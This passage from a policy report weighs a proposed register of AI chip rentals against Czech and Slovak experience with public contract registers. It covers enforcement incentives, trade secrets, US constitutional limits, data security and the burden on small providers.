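By June 2026 the register held more than 9 million contracts from 13,475 public bodies, according to Digitální a informační agentura's *Registru smluv je 10 let, obsahuje více než 9 milionů smluv* (2026). That is 99.8 per cent of the roughly 13,500 bodies to which Bouda and colleagues had estimated the law would apply, but the percentage is not a reliable measure of participation because parliament has since changed the duty and some small towns publish voluntarily. A body that published one contract and withheld 50 would also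 count as taking part.

The effect of the rule is hard to separate from that of the duty to publish, which began a year earlier, in July 2016. The register gained an average of 58,000 contracts a month in its first two years and now gains 90,000. Inflation may explain part of the increase, since it pushes more contracts over a threshold set in koruna.

The values in the register do not help either. Contracts entered by July 2018 totalled almost 8 trillion koruna, or about 4 trillion a year. Before the law, *Registr smluv data a historie*, a Rekonstrukce státu campaign fact sheet, had estimated that about 690 billion koruna of public money a year was hidden from view. Two banks account for 854 billion of the register's total, which suggests that some entries record the size of a financial arrangement rather than a purchase.

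In slides about local government in Slovakia, Šípoš (2016), of the campaign group Transparency International Slovakia, reports that contract publication rose from 4 to 100 per cent. This is probably the share of towns that publish contracts, rather than the share of contracts they publish. In the same comparison, the share of towns with a code of ethics rose only from 6 to 22 per cent. The Slovak Spectator (2013) linked towns' improved openness to the publication law and to changes the towns had made themselves.

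Published contracts can still be incomplete. *Learning from Slovakia's Experience of Contract Publication* (Center for Global Development, 2015) reports that Transparency International Slovakia checked almost 1,100 contracts of municipalities and state-owned companies and found that nearly a fifth lacked some part, often an appendix. Some contracts later disappeared or changed without notice. The Czech law deals with this by treating a contract as unpublished if the online text differs from the signed one, but someone still has to compare the two.

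The rule also gives public bodies a strong reason to seek exemptions. Slovakia's law began with seven, and parliament added 13 more within a year. In Czechia, a 2016 bill to exempt a single state brewery, Budvar, attracted more than 20 amendments. In 2017 the lower house voted to exempt state and municipal companies, which accounted for a quarter of the register's expected value. The Senate resisted, and a narrower version passed. The original Czech law's exemptions would already have cut the value of published contracts from 35.5 billion euros a year to about 12 billion. Cloud companies would probably lobby at least as hard for exemptions.

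A similar rule for computing would make an undeclared rental contract unenforceable. In the earlier example of a developer that rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, the provider could not sue for the 43 million dollars it was owed, and the customer could not sue if the chips failed. This would worry companies that might end up in a dispute. It would have little effect when both sides want secrecy, since the customer can pay in advance and neither needs a court. It would also not affect companies that train models on their own chips, because they have no rental contract.

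Foreign contracts are another weakness. The Czech register law applies whichever country's law governs the contract, but a provider and its customer could agree to settle disputes in a country whose courts would ignore the rule.

### Better forms and company numbers

A standard electronic form makes records easier to compare, but buyers can still leave out information that the law doesn't require. Mexico moved its procurement data to an international standard format in November 2017. Adam, Fazekas and Tóth (2020), in *Measuring the benefits of open contracting*, analysed contracts from the quarters before and after the change. About 20 per cent did not give the number of bids, and 23 per cent had no product code. They attribute these gaps to weak rules about what buyers must collect. In Paraguay, which adopted the same format in 2015, the law did not require buyers to record every bid.

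The EU's eForms are more ambitious, with 40 types of notice and 298 defined items of information. The EU Publications Office's *eForms at midlife* concludes that structured fields help but that "rules alone" are not enough. An academic assessment, *Looking Into the Public Procurement Data Space and eForms*, finds some improvement in completeness, but says it is limited because the European Commission wants the data while national governments and individual buyers have to do the work. In 2025, after the forms had become compulsory, the Open Contracting Partnership said that European data still could not be used to answer basic questions about who bought what, from whom and at what price. The rise in missing award criteria on TED also shows that a new form can make some fields less complete.

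A standard form would be easier for cloud providers than for a small town hall, because providers already hold most of their data in structured systems. An authority could also start with a short form, since there is no older one to replace. The eight entries in the earlier example would be enough if the law made each one compulsory.

Company numbers should work well in computing declarations too, since they would link a customer's rentals at different providers, but they do not identify the company's owners. In the Czech register's first year, almost 45,000 contracts worth 9 billion koruna had a hidden supplier, according to an analysis by the research group EconLab cited by Karlický and colleagues.

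### Checks at entry and published scores

Software can reject a faulty form before it reaches the register. TED's *eForms FAQ* explains that the companies that send notices for buyers can have the notices validated automatically before publication. These checks catch blank fields and impossible dates, but not false answers in the right format.

The Czech register penalizes gaps more heavily. According to *Registr smluv často kladené otázky* (2017), the official FAQ, a contract that lacks required details counts as unpublished, so a blank field can make it void. However, the form did not enforce this rule, since it let users leave all three fields for the contract's value empty.

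Checks on computing declarations could be stricter, because the entries constrain each other. A provider with 10,000 chips can rent out at most 21.6 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. Software can therefore reject a declaration of 30 million, but a declaration of 15 million doesn't show whether the remaining hours went unused or the provider left out a customer.

Publishing scores for missing data puts pressure on those responsible for the gaps. The Public Procurement Data Space has published such scores for missing registration numbers only since 2024, too short a time to show whether they change behaviour. An authority could publish similar scores for each cloud provider, such as the share of its declared chips whose final customer is known, without naming any customers. But a provider could improve its score by leaving out rentals whose final customer it cannot identify, so the authority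 would also have to check the total it declares.

### Checking declarations against payments

Payment records can reveal contracts that nobody filed. Slovak ministries publish invoices and orders as well as contracts, so an invoice without a matching contract points to a missing record. Small Slovak towns have not had to publish copies of their orders since 2012, which makes this check weaker there. Czechia requires only contracts to be published.

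Researchers can also find missing records by comparing two registers. EconLab matched the Czech contract register with tender notices and, with the anti-corruption group Oživení, found that seven large hospitals had bought medicines and supplies worth more than half a billion koruna in six months without competitive tenders. Skuhrovec of EconLab estimated that hospitals spent about 60 billion koruna a year without them. In *Transparency and Open Data in Public Procurement*, Patrucco and Dimand recommend regular audits of procurement data, but the Czech comparison is stronger because it uses a second source.

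An auditor could do something similar with a cloud provider's accounts. Suppose they show 500 million dollars of income from renting AI chips, at an average of two dollars per chip-hour:

500,000,000 ÷ 2 = 250,000,000 chip-hours

If the provider declared only 200 million chip-hours, 50 million are missing, which is what 5,700 chips would supply in a year. But if the average price was 2.50 dollars, the income matches the declaration and nothing is missing. The auditor therefore needs the invoices as well as the total. State auditors can routinely see public bodies' payment ledgers but not a private company's invoices, so the law would have to grant access to them. For computing that a company uses itself, the auditor would have to rely on chip inventories and electricity bills.

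### When it pays a provider to file

A provider that cares only about money will file a declaration when:

cost of filing < chance of detection × penalty

The cost of filing includes any business the provider loses as a result. If declaring a customer loses the provider 5 million dollars in business and the penalty for hiding that customer is 20 million, filing is cheaper on average only if the chance of detection exceeds 5 ÷ 20, or 25 per cent. Other assumptions change that figure considerably.

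| Assumption | Cost of filing | Loss if caught | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of $20 million | $5 million | $20 million | Above 25% |
| Same fine, and the customer also leaves when the provider is caught | $5 million | $25 million | Above 20% |
| Same fine, but the provider has only $8 million to pay it | $5 million | $8 million | Above 62.5% |
| Ten hidden customers, one fine of $20 million | $50 million | $20 million | No rate is enough |

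The last case shows why the fine should rise with the number of hidden customers. A flat fine could deter a provider with one secret client but not one whose business depends on secret clients. The 8 million dollar case matters because a provider can put its riskiest business in a small subsidiary, unless the law makes the parent company liable.

Detection is probably the weakest part. Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling assumed that about 25 per cent of cases are detected, and perhaps as few as 10 per cent. At a 10 per cent detection rate, the penalty in the example would have to exceed 50 million dollars. Hidden customers may be easier to detect than smuggled chips, because the provider's staff and records are in one place, but nobody has measured how often they are detected.

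A government can rely less on detection if it gives registered providers something they want. Suppose a provider expects to earn 30 million dollars from new chips and can get a licence for them only if it registers. If it doesn't register, it loses the 30 million whether or not anyone inspects it, so it will register as long as doing so costs less than that. Grid connections could work the same way if electricity companies asked for a registration number before switching on the supply. The American export rule of November 2026 already uses this approach for chip deliveries, by presuming a restricted use when a data centre withholds information about its customers.

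A benefit gets the provider onto the register but does not guarantee that its declarations are complete. It could register, collect its licence and leave out the one customer it wants to hide. The authority would still have to detect the omission, but if it could withdraw the licence, the provider would lose 50 million dollars instead of 20 million, so a detection rate above 10 per cent would be enough to deter the omission.

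The threat weakens once the provider has its chips, unless it needs the authority's approval for later deliveries or must renew its registration to keep its power supply. Officials may also hesitate to cut off a data centre that hospitals and banks use. A smaller sanction, such as refusing an increase in power, would be easier to carry out. These sanctions would not deter a provider that can buy chips outside the licensing system and already has a power supply.

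### Public buyers and cloud customers

Procurement reforms had advantages that a computing register would lack. Public bodies in Czechia and Slovakia already had to disclose information on request, and state auditors could inspect their accounts. Public bodies also cannot move abroad to avoid a publication law, and suppliers seeking government contracts expect some publicity.

Cloud customers expect secrecy, and large providers sell it to them. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law journal article, describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers hold their own encryption keys. They also offer "confidential computing", which keeps data in a protected part of the hardware during processing so that the provider's staff cannot read it. A customer evading export controls has a much stronger reason to hide its activity than a town that forgot to upload a contract.

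Providers and customers can also move abroad to avoid the new duty. Even if only a few do, they might include every company the authority was looking for. Making registration a condition of supplying chips would help, because the condition can still apply after the chips move to another country, though only where export law reaches.

The benefits of publication may not carry over either. The average number of bidders for Slovak tenders rose from 1.6 in 2010 to 3.7 in 2014, according to the Center for Global Development. Adam and colleagues compared similar contracts from the year before and the year after the reform, but their results depended on which contracts they included, and the government changed and other rules took effect at about the same time. They found no consistent short-term effect on competition, prices or corruption risks across Slovakia, Mexico and Paraguay. These results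 are about how well governments buy, so they do not contradict the evidence that the contract registers brought in records.

### Trade secrets

The most common business objection is that declarations would reveal trade secrets. Competitors could learn a lot from a record that a developer had rented 10,000 chips for 90 days, including roughly when the developer might release a new model. A provider's full customer list would be just as useful to its rivals.

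Companies in Slovakia raised similar fears about their know-how, and Bouda and colleagues found no sign that publication had hurt them. But this is only weak reassurance, because a road repair contract reveals less than details of a large training run would. Czech law allows public bodies to black out trade secrets. Under a compromise that Rekonstrukce státu described while the bill was before parliament, state and municipal companies that wrongly withheld part of a contract as a trade secret could correct the mistake without the contract becoming void. A filing rule could give cloud providers a similar period to correct mistakes.

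A computing register need not be public, and keeping it confidential would answer most of this objection. Confidentiality would also make deterrence easier. If it cut the business a provider loses by declaring a customer from 5 million dollars to 1 million, a 20-million-dollar penalty would deter non-filing at a detection rate of 5 per cent instead of 25. But outsiders could not check the records, just as they cannot check those in the EU's data-centre database. The authority could partly make up for this by giving an independent auditor access and publishing the auditor's estimate of coverage.

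### Constitutional limits in the United States

American customers could argue that compulsory reporting is an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, and providers could argue that it is compelled speech under the First. Lu expects the outcome to depend mainly on what the government asks for.

Courts have generally held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a company in the ordinary course of business. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) the Supreme Court applied this to the telephone numbers a person dials. Lu argues that the amount of computing a customer bought and the logs of its use would probably fall under the same rule. The content of a customer's files has a stronger claim to protection, especially if the customer has encrypted them, because encryption is a deliberate step to keep others out. Courts disagree on whether customers give up that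 protection by accepting a provider's terms of service.

Lu also suggests that a provider might count as the government's agent if it has no purpose of its own for monitoring customers. This argument would not apply to billing records, which the provider needs anyway, but it would be more likely to apply to a system installed only to tell the authority which customers were training models.

Under the First Amendment, courts apply a lenient test to required commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Lu expects requirements to report the time and size of a training run, and customers' names and payment details, to pass. A requirement to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks might not, because the provider would have to give an opinion. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal included such a requirement, and a provider that could not see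 the customer's data would have had little basis for its judgement.

Lu thinks that a law forcing providers to build a way around their own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock a gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone by other means before the courts settled the question. These are one author's predictions, but they suggest that a law could fairly safely require most of the eight entries in the earlier example. The type of workload is the least certain if the provider has to infer it instead of reporting what the customer stated.

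A rule that voided undeclared rentals would raise a separate legal question about contractual freedom. In Czechia, opponents of the contract register told the Constitutional Court that such a rule violated contractual freedom and applied retroactively to older contracts when the parties amended them, according to the Ústavní soud's *Pl. ÚS 32/17*. The court left the law in place in January 2019, epravo.cz's *Seznamte se registr smluv* reports. But that case concerned public money, and a court might be less willing to void a contract between two private companies.

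### Security and small providers

A central list of chip locations and customers would be easy to steal because it would be small. The Czech register holds almost 7 terabytes of documents, but a list of 1,000 data centres with a few dozen fields each would fit in an email attachment. One leak could expose the whole list. The authority could store customers' names separately from site locations and leave detailed logs with the providers until it needed them. This would make leaks less damaging but slow down checks, because officials would have to combine the records to compare them.

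Governments may want to exempt military computing. The Czech and Slovak registers exempt contracts on national security and intelligence. A similar exemption in a computing register would make comparisons of declared chips with imports unreliable, unless officials with security clearance added the exempt chips to the total.

Checking customers' identities costs small providers more than uploading existing documents. Slovakia's central register of contracts cost between 15,000 and 20,000 euros to build and about 3,000 a year to maintain, and some Slovak officials told researchers that publishing contracts took less time than answering individual requests for them. If a small cloud company with an income of 5 million dollars spent 200 dollars checking each of its 300 customers, it would pay 60,000 dollars, or 1.2 per cent of its income. The larger cost might be losing customers to providers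 that ask fewer questions.

Czechia exempted most small municipalities and all contracts worth 50,000 koruna or less. Bouda and colleagues warned that buyers could split a large contract into pieces below that limit. A developer could split a training run in the same way, so small cloud providers could have lighter duties but not a complete exemption.

### Reporting less about each customer

Providers could also reveal less in their reports. Lu suggests using chips with built-in meters to send the authority only what it needs to confirm that a customer is following the rules, but acknowledges that the scheme may become less useful as regulators receive less information.

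If each of the four providers in the earlier example reported only that its customer was below 10^25 operations, the authority could not tell that the training run had used 3.1 × 10^25 in total. It needs each provider to report the amount of computing used, along with a customer code that is the same across providers. A separate office could hold the list linking codes to names and release a name only when the combined total passed the threshold, though it would have to make sure that no customer had two codes.
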